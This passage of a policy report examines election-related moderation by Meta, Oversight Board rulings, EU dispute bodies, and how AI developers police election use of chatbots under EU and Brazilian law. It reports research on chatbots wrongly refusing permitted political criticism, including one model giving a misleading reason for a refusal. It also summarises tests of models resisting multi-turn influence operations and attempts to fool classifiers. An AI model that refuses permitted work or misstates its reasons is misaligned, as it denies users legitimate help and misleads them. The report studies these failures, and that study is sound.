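A company can also close a report because it has too few reviewers. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, used Instagram's ordinary reporting tool to report 150 accounts and 103 posts that its researchers considered hateful or extremist. According to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026), Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts. In 20 cases it replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. Instagram's rules may allow some of what the ADL reported, so the low removal rate doesn't show how many violations it missed. The 20 replies are better evidence of inadequate review because Instagram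 itself acknowledged that it had not reviewed those reports.

If a reviewer does open the Alder County post and leaves it up, the resident can ask Meta to look again, but by then it may be Tuesday afternoon.

### Following an appeal

An appeal against an account penalty can stall at even more points. The volunteer who shared the true "polls close at 7" graphic in five groups received five strikes. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) points out that Meta's own pages give different thresholds for a 30-day block on creating content. On one page, five strikes can bring the block, while on another it takes ten. The volunteer therefore can't tell from the rules whether the penalty is a second mistake, on top of the wrongful strikes.

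To appeal, the volunteer has to find a working form, which people who have lost a whole account sometimes can't do. Software may then decide the appeal, as in the Al-Shifa case, where a classifier's high confidence was enough for an appeal to be rejected. If the appeal goes to a person instead, Meta may not review it during a busy period. EU law gives users a right to more than an automated answer to a complaint, but it doesn't apply in Alder County, which is in the United States.

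### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a disabled account

The Board's account decision, published on 4 June 2026, was its first ruling on whether Meta was right to disable an account permanently.

An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers put a bullseye over a female journalist's face in two posts. Meta reviewed the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. In its first internal review, Meta removed a different post, which insulted her, but left the threats up. It found them in a second review and disabled the account.

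The Board upheld the ban and agreed that all five posts Meta had referred to it broke the rules. But it criticised the delay for leaving the journalist exposed to a serious threat, and anyone without her contacts would have had no way to get help. The account's owner also missed chances to change his behaviour, because Meta acted on several violations only during the later review.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts, or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they couldn't appeal, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. People who are happy with Meta's decisions have little reason to write to the Board, and the Board did not verify each story, so the comments can't show how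 often Meta makes mistakes. They are more useful for finding where the appeals process fails.

The Board responded with principles for Meta and other companies, which should explain clearly what leads to a permanent ban, give users detailed reasons, share information about accounts that credibly threaten violence, offer fair appeals, and publish figures on disabled accounts by rule, region and language. The Board wrote that it was making no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, though some summaries of the decision call these points recommendations, including one by SMEX, a digital-rights group that works in West Asia and North Africa.

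Meta must respond to the Oversight Board's formal recommendations within 60 days, though they aren't binding, according to the Board's *Public Comments Portal*. Principles start no such deadline. Meta promised in a January notice, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), to implement the Board's decision. Because the Board agreed with the ban, Meta could do so without changing anything. Meta welcomed the decision in June and said it would update its notice after a review, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

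The Board can't yet help other users who lose an account. Writing as a Board member in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell says it has no mandate to accept account appeals, though it hopes to take more such cases. The Board would also be too slow for most campaigns, since it took four and a half months to decide this case.

### What an appeal needs to undo a mistake

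Users need to know what they are appealing against. DRF's *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026), a submission to the Oversight Board, argues that people can't make their case when Meta doesn't tell them which post brought the strike or which rule it broke. If the Alder County volunteer had shared 30 posts that week, they couldn't tell from a notice reading "misinformation" which one had brought the strike. McConnell notes that Meta has launched an AI support assistant that can help users see why a post came down and track an appeal. This could supply the missing reasons, but it wouldn't reverse a wrong decision.

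The user also needs a way to explain the post. The Board wants companies to accept written reasons and to consider letting users mark a post as news reporting or satire. The volunteer could then write that the county had shortened its polling hours that afternoon and link to the notice. Without this explanation, the second reviewer would check the same state website as the first and again conclude that polls close at 8.

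New information helps only if someone considers it. The Board warns against running an appeal through the same automated process with the same inputs and expecting a different result. Human reviewers can also repeat their earlier decisions, and SMEX points to a Board recommendation from October 2025 that they should not judge appeals against those decisions. The new reviewer must also be allowed to overrule the classifier and the company's database. A reviewer who has to follow a database entry with the old closing time will reject the appeal, however good the volunteer's evidence is.

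Finally, a successful appeal has to undo everything that followed from the mistake. For the volunteer, that means restoring all five posts, cancelling all five strikes, lifting the block on new posts and removing the graphic from the bank. Other accounts may need restoring too. In the Board's case, Meta disabled further accounts linked to the same person. This makes sense after a correct ban, but after a wrongful one it could take down a second page the volunteer runs for a local charity. Some people who wrote to the Board said they had opened new accounts to get help, and that Meta had disabled those too for evading the first ban. A campaign also needs its ads and administrators' access restored. In the No Kings case, these came back later than the page itself.

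In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues propose requiring human review before a platform permanently bans an established, human-run account. They exempt newer and automated accounts from this requirement because one operator can create hundreds of accounts a second, too many for any team to review. They also suggest considering temporary restrictions while a review is under way. The Oversight Board wants penalties between a restriction on livestreaming and a permanent ban.

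Milder penalties are a good idea in general, but they offer less protection close to a vote. A 30-day suspension that starts on 10 October lasts beyond a 3 November election, so for a campaign it is no better than a permanent ban. Limiting how often the account can post would be much less damaging.

### How few errors appeals reveal

Even a well-designed appeal process uncovers only a small part of a platform's mistakes. Suppose a platform wrongly penalises 50,000 people during a campaign. If 2% of them appeal and 60% of those 1,000 appeals succeed, the company learns of 600 errors and misses the other 49,400, or 98.8%.

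The company has also reviewed 400 of the hidden errors and upheld them, so it will probably record them as correct decisions that survived an appeal.

People who did break a rule also appeal. If 4,000 of them lose their appeals, the company can truthfully report that it reversed only 12% of its decisions on appeal. That sounds reassuring, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about the 50,000. The audit of Facebook's political ads found a real gap of this kind between reversals and errors.

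Comparing platforms by the number of successful appeals can be even more misleading. Here, the invented Platform B makes a fifth as many mistakes as Platform A but has an appeal form that people can find:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly penalised | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who appeal | 2% | 15% |
| Share of those appeals that succeed | 60% | 80% |
| Errors that appeals reveal | 600 | 1,200 |

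Platform B appears twice as bad. Platform A could make its record look even better by hiding the appeal form. A regulator that rewarded low reversal totals would encourage companies to do this.

A reversal also has to come while the post or account can still affect the vote. If half of Platform A's 600 successful appeals end after the polls close, only 300 of the 50,000 people get their post or account back in time.

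### Appeals without an answer

Groups that help users have recorded many appeals that seem to have gone unanswered. In Repro Uncensored's records for the first half of 2026, only a third of the known appeals had a documented response. Some users may have received an answer without telling the group, so this figure is not Meta's response rate.

Press accounts also differ on how many incidents the group recorded on Meta's platforms in those six months, and 514 is the more reliable figure. An Infobae heading attributes the total for all platforms to Meta, but the text below it gives Meta's share as about 78%, which fits 514.

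*Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes a larger set of 3,520 cases from 2021 to 2025, which the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh examined with a researcher at Utrecht University. 7amleh had submitted 2,828 appeals to Meta for the users, and nearly half received no response. The cases came from people who sought the group's help, and they did not concern elections in particular. But 7amleh filed the appeals itself, so it can tell better than most outsiders which ones Meta answered. The cases also predate Meta's replacement of reviewers in 2026, so that change can't explain the missing responses.

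### Independent dispute bodies in the EU

One of the EU's independent dispute bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and accepted about 12,400 of them. It had decided more than 10,200 by the end of that month:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
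| Decided for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Including default decisions would raise this to 88%, but a default decision means only that the platform failed to supply the evidence. Neither figure is an error rate for the platforms, because users and campaign groups chose which cases to bring. MyJoyOnline notes that the cases show only part of a system in which platforms remove hundreds of millions of items a year in Europe.

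The Centre disagreed with 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a post up. It disagreed less often about alleged misinformation, the category closest to false claims about voting. There it overturned 31% of 310 decisions to leave posts up and upheld all 12 removals.

The process works worst for account suspensions. The Centre accepted more than 4,600 disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100. Across all platforms, the Centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and overturned about 35%. In the other cases it decided, the user won by default. None of the Centre's decisions are binding, and a default win gives the platform no new reason to restore an account.

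A campaign would often be over before the Centre reached a decision. Decisions took 65 days on average and ranged from about two weeks to three months. Hungary voted on 12 April 2026, after an official campaign of 50 days. At the average speed, a Hungarian user would have had to file by 6 February, two weeks before the campaign began, to get an answer by election day. The user would also have had to fill in the form in another language, because the Centre doesn't offer one in Hungarian.

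Part of the delay comes from the Centre waiting up to 30 days for a platform to send the disputed content before the Centre may decide by default. A platform that never replies can therefore use up more than half of a 50-day campaign. A Romanian user disputed a TikTok suspension in March 2025, but the Centre did not receive the post behind it until May, the month of Romania's presidential election. The Centre found that the post broke no rule, and TikTok accepted the decision. The account may have had nothing to do with politics, but a campaign volunteer could have faced the same wait.

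A quick decision doesn't help if the platform ignores it. In March 2026 International Media Support, a media-development organisation, disputed TikTok's decision to leave up a video about the war in Ukraine that used AI to fake a newsreader's words. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's own policy on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April. A similar video about a candidate could still be online on election day, weeks after someone challenged it and even after an independent reviewer had agreed with the challenge. The Centre also sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate-speech cases from three civil-society groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

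The Centre also refuses disputes about impersonation and hacked accounts, two of the problems a candidate is most likely to have. If the Lula campaign had been in the EU when Meta mistook its ad for an impersonation, the Centre could not have taken the case.

### Fast channels and who gets to use them

A company can give some people a quicker way to reach it, such as a dedicated form or an employee on call. Skeadas and colleagues suggest offering this to activists and journalists, with reviewers who know the local context.

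Election officials have an especially strong case. When the Alder County clerk reports the post about voting on Wednesday, the reviewer doesn't have to investigate, because the clerk's office runs the election. The office's answer can also settle every other report and appeal about the same claim. Candidates are less reliable judges of what is false, but a wrongful suspension harms them most in the final week before the vote. Journalists may need help when someone threatens them and when opponents report their work to get it removed.

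Such channels can easily become a privilege. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case had an informal one through people she knew, and SMEX argues that relying on personal contacts violates the principle of non-discrimination. A formal channel with published criteria would be fairer, but it would still leave out a first-time candidate who doesn't know it exists or a volunteer who fits none of its categories.

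A fast channel for some appeals can slow the ordinary queue. Suppose ten reviewers each handle 12 appeals an hour, and 960 appeals are waiting ten hours before the polls close. Together they can finish in eight hours. If the company moves four of them to a fast channel, the remaining six can handle only 720 appeals in that time, and 240 people will get their answer too late. Companies should add staff for a fast channel instead of taking them from the ordinary queue, and publish response times for both.

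Officials can also misuse a fast channel. An election official who belongs to the governing party might use it to report criticism of how the office is run. The clerk's reports should therefore get priority only when they concern facts about voting, such as dates, places and eligibility. Following the Board's principle that users should be told when a government asked for a review of their account would discourage abuse and give those users something specific to contest.

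A company could avoid some of the unfairness by prioritizing appeals by subject as well as by person. Any appeal about when, where or how to vote would join the fast queue, whoever filed it, and reviewers would check the claim with the county. After one call to the clerk in Alder County, they could remove the post about Wednesday, restore the volunteer's graphic, and cancel the strikes of everyone else who had shared the graphic.

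## How AI developers police election use of their models

Suppose the Alder County volunteer had asked a chatbot to write the post about the 7 p.m. closing time. The chatbot's developer would have received the request in private, before anyone published the post. The developer's software could have let the chatbot answer, made it refuse, or pointed the volunteer to an official source. If the software flagged the volunteer for spreading false voting information, it could also have sent a warning or restricted or banned the account.

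Acting this early can keep a false post from ever existing, but the developer knows less than a social media platform does because it can't see whether anyone will publish the text or how many people will read it. Only the volunteer and the developer can see the request, so the county clerk can't report it. Mistakes also stay private. If a chatbot wrongly refuses to write a leaflet, one person gives up or tries another chatbot, whereas thousands of followers may notice when a platform wrongly suspends a campaign.

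### From trained refusals to investigators

Developers first train the model to decline some requests. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company trains its Claude models on a set of written principles, and human trainers review responses and reinforce the better ones. Those trainers influence a large number of later refusals, but their work does not include checking refusals in live conversations.

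Separate classifiers check conversations as they happen. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves Claude models, each with instructions or extra training for spotting one kind of violation. A request worded to fool the chatbot may therefore also fool a classifier from the same family of models. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Its staff "may review flagged content", which doesn't commit the company to reviewing any particular case.

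For businesses that connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic bases warnings on continuing violations across the entire account. A company that runs a voter-information service on Claude could therefore get a warning because of what its users typed. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, even if a member's own account is in good standing.

People have the clearest role in investigations of coordinated abuse, which both companies assign to dedicated teams. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on wider covert operations. A classifier that processes each request separately might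 have passed those edits as office work. OpenAI considered the evidence together and concluded that it pointed to a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

### Who reviews a suspension

Anthropic has described human review of penalties differently over time. Its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) said that severe actions such as suspensions were "accompanied by careful human review to prevent false positives". In October 2024, its *U.S. elections readiness* said that automated systems enforced the company's policies and that people audited those systems. Its April 2026 election statement mentions classifiers and a threat-intelligence team but does not say who reviews suspensions.

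These statements could all describe the same practice, since a company can audit its software and also have someone check each suspension. Only Anthropic can confirm whether it still keeps its February 2024 promise. The promise is too old to be good evidence of what the company does in 2026, and its absence from a later statement isn't evidence that the company broke it.

Anthropic bans so many accounts that a person is unlikely to review each ban carefully. According to the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 875 people working six hours every day. Many bans may need little thought, because Anthropic also bans accounts created from countries it doesn't serve. It could still have people review the much smaller number of bans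 that concern elections.

### What Anthropic tested in April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test using 600 prompts. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which probably means that Sonnet got one wrong. Anthropic didn't say whether Sonnet fulfilled a harmful request or declined a legitimate one.

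Including legitimate requests makes this a much better test than one with only harmful prompts, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful half but only 50% overall.

The correct answers also depend on the policy in force. In 2024 Anthropic did not allow anyone to use Claude to promote a candidate or party. Using Claude to write a campaign leaflet would have broken that rule, but the 2026 test may count the same leaflet as a correct response.

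A second test simulated longer conversations in which someone tries to run an influence operation step by step, using tactics such as fake personas. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run such a campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half, though Anthropic said the models would still need substantial human direction.

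For ordinary questions about voting, redirecting the user can be more useful than refusing. Claude shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a non-partisan service, when a US user asks about matters such as polling places. On more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web for current information 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. These figures don't measure whether the answers were right. A model that searches could still rely on the state's website, as the Alder County reviewer did.

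### What a 600-prompt test can establish

By the rule of three, a model that makes no mistakes on 300 legitimate prompts could still wrongly refuse up to 1% of similar requests. The same limit applies to how often it might answer harmful prompts after refusing all 300 in a test.

If harmful requests are rare, most refusals could be wrong, as with flagged posts. For example, if 1,000 of a million election requests were harmful and a model refused all 1,000 plus 1% of the rest, only about one in eleven of its refusals would be correct.

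Even the 1% limit holds only if the test prompts resemble real ones. Anthropic said it based them on how people actually talk to Claude about elections, but it didn't describe them as a random sample of real requests. Good test questions can be hard to write. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes how a model wrote more than 700 questions about European elections from examples by outside experts. Staff checked a random 64 of them and found that 89% were relevant.

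The influence-operation scores leave more room for abuse, because an operator can keep trying. If each new conversation had an independent 6% chance of succeeding against Opus 4.7, ten attempts would have a 46% chance of at least one success. Against Sonnet 4.6, with a 10% chance per conversation, the figure would be 65%. Real attempts are not independent, however, and an average of 94% could come from a model that resists every tactic fairly well or from one that resists most tactics perfectly and nearly always fails against a few. Anthropic could show which by publishing results for each tactic.

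Account-level detection can also pick up repeated attempts. Anthropic points out that deployed models have extra monitoring, so the rate of successful abuse may be lower than in the test.

These tests assessed how the models responded, not how well Anthropic chooses which accounts to ban. A model could answer all 600 prompts correctly while a separate classifier wrongly flagged thousands of campaign workers. To measure live enforcement, Anthropic would need to audit a sample of real refusals and bans and repeat the tests for each new model.

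### OpenAI's rules and appeals

OpenAI mainly restricts campaigning at scale. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lets campaigns use its products for internal memos, research and speeches that a person will deliver. It forbids anyone, including people outside official campaigns, from producing or automatically distributing campaign messages at scale. Messages tailored to particular groups of voters break the rule "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". Human review doesn't exempt these messages because OpenAI is trying to limit mass persuasion as well as mistakes.

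The Alder County volunteer could ask ChatGPT for a neutral reminder that polls close at 7, because this doesn't support or oppose anyone. Asking for 50 versions that each urge a different neighbourhood to vote for the same candidate would break the rule. A classifier that checked requests individually might miss this if the volunteer asked for each version in a separate chat. OpenAI would have to look at the whole account to notice, and some patterns would still be ambiguous, because a speechwriter may also ask for many drafts.

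In October 2026 OpenAI added an option between answering and refusing. According to an update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), requests for pictures of election interference, or for pictures that might discourage voting, now produce cartoon-like images instead of photorealistic ones. OpenAI still forbids using the cartoons to interfere in an election. Giving a cartoon to a satirist who wanted realism does much less harm than refusing the request, so OpenAI can reasonably apply this measure at a lower threshold than it would use for a ban.

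ChatGPT also shows US voting information from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote. Democracy Works compiles the information with state and local officials and monitors changes. An Alder County voter might therefore get the right closing time from ChatGPT if the county's notice reached Democracy Works that afternoon.

A user who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal by email or through its support service. OpenAI says it "may" notify the user of the reasons for a penalty and "may reassess" the decision. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the penalty. Anthropic users who have been banned must log in with the banned account to find the appeal form, and Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than usual. Neither company's page gives a deadline for a reply, so a campaign worker who loses access on the Sunday before an election can't count on getting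 it back by Tuesday.

ChatGPT users can publish links to their conversations and share customised versions of the chatbot, called GPTs. OpenAI says in its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the compliance plan it gave Brazil's electoral court, that it can disable a shared link if it takes action over the linked conversation. It can also block the sharing of a GPT after automated checks, and the GPT's creator can appeal. For election content in Brazil, authorities can use a dedicated portal, but OpenAI tells candidates and parties to use its general reporting form. This limits candidates' privileges, but it also leaves someone impersonated by a GPT the day before the vote with no special way to report it.

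### Google and other developers

Google is harder to compare because its election statement covers search, advertising and YouTube as well as AI. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found that the statement did not discuss policies or guardrails to stop people from making deceptive content with Gemini or Google's image and video models. He credits Google with marking AI-generated media so that others can identify it, but marking helps only after someone has made the content.

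Google also treats election questions differently across its products. In a quick test in June, Bernard found that Google's default search left out AI answers on elections, while the Gemini app and a separate AI search mode gave them. The compliance plan Google filed with the Brazilian court, *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), covers Gemini along with YouTube and search.

Other developers had disclosed less when Bernard compared them. Meta's election statement did not mention safeguards for Meta AI, whose name filter later failed in Brazil. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, had no clear election policy.

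Written policies are also weak evidence of how chatbots behave. In March 2026, Brazil banned chatbots from recommending candidates, but The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported in April that they were still answering users who asked which candidate was best, and each of those answers was a violation that enforcement missed.

### When refusing is the mistake

A chatbot that refuses a permitted request has taken a wrongful action, even though it removes nothing from public view. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measured how often this may happen with political criticism. Meta finances the independent trust that funds the Board, and one of the ten models tested was Meta's, but Meta had no role in the research.

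The Board compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place it chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It gave each model seven requests about each target and repeated each request five times. Technical failures reduced the number of responses from a possible 14,000 to 13,524.

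Two of the seven requests asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The figures for eight of the models were:

| | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
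| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or was neutral. The software it used to sort responses agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390, so sorting errors are too few to explain the gap. The size of the gap is less certain. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a range from 2.75 to 27.1. The test covered only ten places and two kinds of critical material, and repeating a request five times doesn't make up for that.

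Other requests asked the models to justify violence against the authorities or to write satire about it. Gemini 3 Pro refused 96% of these but only 1% of the requests for ordinary criticism of permissive governments, so a developer can keep both missed violations and wrongful actions low. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast seem to show the usual trade-off between the two, since they never refused ordinary criticism but declined only 72% and 73% of the requests about violence.

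Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the "clear implication" is that the models somehow reflect the restrictions of repressive countries. His conclusion goes further than the study, which could not determine the cause. Training data may be part of it, since research in Nature, described by Fortune (2026), found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into the data and can influence answers about China.

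Taiwan is a difficulty for any explanation based only on local law. It protects political speech, yet the models refused about 24% of requests to criticise its authorities, compared with about 11% for the other four permissive places. They may have learned to avoid topics that people often call sensitive, whatever the law allows. (The Board's table of refusals about Taiwan appears to attach the wrong names to six models. It lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, which the study elsewhere says never refused. The averages don't depend on the names.)

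The models' explanations did not help identify the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president, with the explanation that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country", but it made all five flyers the Board requested about Donald Trump. A user who believed the explanation would think that Anthropic had a general ban on such flyers. Developers can learn more from paired requests that differ only in the name than from these explanations.

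Some refusals may have been meant to protect the user, because distributing such a flyer in Thailand can be a crime. But the Board sent its requests from Australia, where making one is legal. A model could write the flyer and add a warning about local law, which would also be more useful than a refusal to Thai citizens abroad who want to campaign before an election at home.

A refusal is not always an error. Meta AI refused to draw a Lula flag, for example, as Meta intended under Brazil's rules. An auditor should therefore ask whether a refusal follows the developer's policy and, separately, whether that policy is too broad.

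The study tested the models alone, in English, in March 2026, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so it measured trained refusals, not what users see in each company's app. The Claude models were also older than the ones in Anthropic's April tests, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

### Missing figures on wrongful bans

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than about its refusals. The figures in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) allow a comparison with the first half of 2026:

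| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 4% | 11% |

Most of the increase in bans was recent, since Anthropic's January 2026 edition reported only 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. The higher rate of successful appeals could mean that the company was banning more people by mistake or had become better at correcting its mistakes. As with appeals on social media, the rate can't measure how many wrongly banned users never appealed.

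Anthropic doesn't break these totals down by policy, so readers can't tell from them how many bans concerned elections. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no headline totals for bans or appeals. The companies' EU reports add some detail, but Anthropic's covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the EU law. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so its suspension total would overstate how many people lost access.

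None of these headline figures shows what share of political users a developer banned by mistake, how often its chatbot refuses legitimate election requests from real users, how many penalties a person checked before they took effect, or how long political users waited for an appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI could calculate most of this from their own records, though they would need people to judge which bans and refusals were wrong.

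### The privacy cost of human review

Human reviewers would have to read private conversations. A campaign worker may have told a chatbot about an unannounced strategy, and an undecided voter may have discussed religion or immigration status. A reviewer could recognise someone or leak what they learn. Governments can also demand stored conversations. OpenAI received 146 government requests for users' content in the first half of 2026. That is few for such a large service, but the risk is serious for an opposition activist.

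Much of the useful measurement requires little reading of users' messages. A sample of 865 was enough to audit a platform's removals and would also be enough for election-related bans. That is fewer than one in 13,000 of the accounts that Anthropic banned in six months. The company could show reviewers only the messages that led to the ban, remove names where possible, and record who opened each message.

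Looking for missed violations is much more intrusive, because auditors would have to read the conversations of users who had not been flagged. Test prompts are a better way to find them because, like the test ads researchers submitted in 2022, they can reveal a gap in enforcement without anyone reading users' messages.

When a banned user appeals, the developer can ask for permission to read the relevant conversation. Reviewing all 398,000 of Anthropic's appeals at five minutes each would have taken about 31 people working six hours a day for the six months. The company could afford that, and a person would make the final decision on every disputed ban without reading the conversations of users who had not appealed.

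## What laws and voluntary standards require

In the United States, no general federal law requires Anthropic to have a person decide disputed bans. EU law requires human involvement in handling social media users' complaints, and Brazil's electoral court wrote new rules for the 2026 campaign. Neither the EU nor Brazil generally requires a person to approve an automated decision before it takes effect.

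### What EU users can demand

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) allows a platform's software to delete a post without a person's involvement. If Alder County were in an EU country and software deleted the volunteer's post about the 7 p.m. closing time, most of the Act's protections for the volunteer would begin after the deletion. The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most other online services since February 2024.

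Under Article 17, the platform must tell the volunteer which rule the post broke, what facts it relied on, and whether it used software to find the post or decide the case. The same duty covers suspensions and reduced reach. Article 24 requires platforms to send these explanations to the EU's public database. Researchers can use the database to count automated decisions, but they can't tell from the entries which ones were wrong.

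Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report regularly on their use of automated moderation and its possible error rate. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to publish these reports every six months and to break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. A Slovak voter could therefore learn something about how accurately the software handles posts in Slovak, but not how accurately it handles Slovak posts about voting.

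A volunteer whose post is deleted has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". It does not require a person to approve the original deletion. The post can stay down until the volunteer notices, complains and gets an answer.

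The wording also leaves open how much the person must do. A reviewer who phones the county would satisfy it, but a company might argue that it is also enough for an employee to supervise software and read a few of its draft answers. Article 20 requires timely handling but sets no deadline, so an answer that arrives after the polls close could still be lawful.

Article 21 lets the volunteer take the dispute to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 in very complex cases.

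### Election risks and enforcement in the EU

Even when no one complains, Article 34 also requires the largest platforms to assess every year how their services, including their moderation systems, could harm elections and civic debate. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, and Article 37 requires an independent audit of their compliance. The assessment must also cover freedom of expression, so both wrongful removals and missed violations can be election risks.

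In March 2024 the European Commission issued guidelines on applying Article 35 of the Digital Services Act to elections. It recommended that platforms have a dedicated team for each election, with enough people who know the local language and politics. It suggested having measures in place one to six months before the campaign period and keeping them for at least a month after the vote. It also recommended a procedure for urgent incidents and a review after the election. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that ignores them may have to show the Commission that its own measures work equally well.

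In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks linked to its recommendations and political ads, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. In October 2025 it reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. Meta denied breaking the law. If the Commission confirms that view, Meta would have to let users like the volunteer send the county's notice with an appeal.

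The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading account checkmarks, X's ad archive and researchers' access to data. In that case, the Commission did not rule on how many election posts a platform may wrongly remove, or what staff must do when they supervise complaints.

### Whether the AI Act and data-protection law add a duty

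The EU's AI Act has a much more detailed rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design certain systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, guard against automation bias, override results and stop the systems. The rule would suit election moderation well, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. A classifier that removes posts giving false poll closing times can affect an election, but its purpose is to enforce a platform's rules, so the Act's human-oversight article probably does not cover ordinary content moderation. The Act's history supports this reading, since the European Parliament proposed adding the largest social media platforms' recommendation systems to the list and the final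 law left them out. The article would more likely cover a system built to favour one candidate.

The rule would have come too late for the 2026 campaigns anyway. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include the election category, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

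Data-protection law is more likely to apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Removing a candidate's account during a campaign might qualify, though removing one holiday photo rarely would. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court treated a hidden restriction on X as such a decision. X's software had reduced the reach of an account that Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher, used for his work.

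Even where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, a company can make a fully automated decision if it is necessary for the company's contract with the user, authorised by law, or based on the user's explicit consent. If the company relies on the contract or consent, it must let the user obtain human intervention and contest the decision. As under the Digital Services Act, a human might not be involved until after the penalty is imposed.

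European data-protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a platform whose reviewers almost always follow a classifier's score might still be making automated decisions, though the case did not concern moderation.

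### Brazil's rules for 2026

Brazil has no comprehensive social media law, so its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) sets the rules for platforms at election time. The court has expanded these rules since 2020 (Martins, 2026, *Brazil's Electoral Court Wants Platform Compliance Plans. Can It Enforce Them?*).

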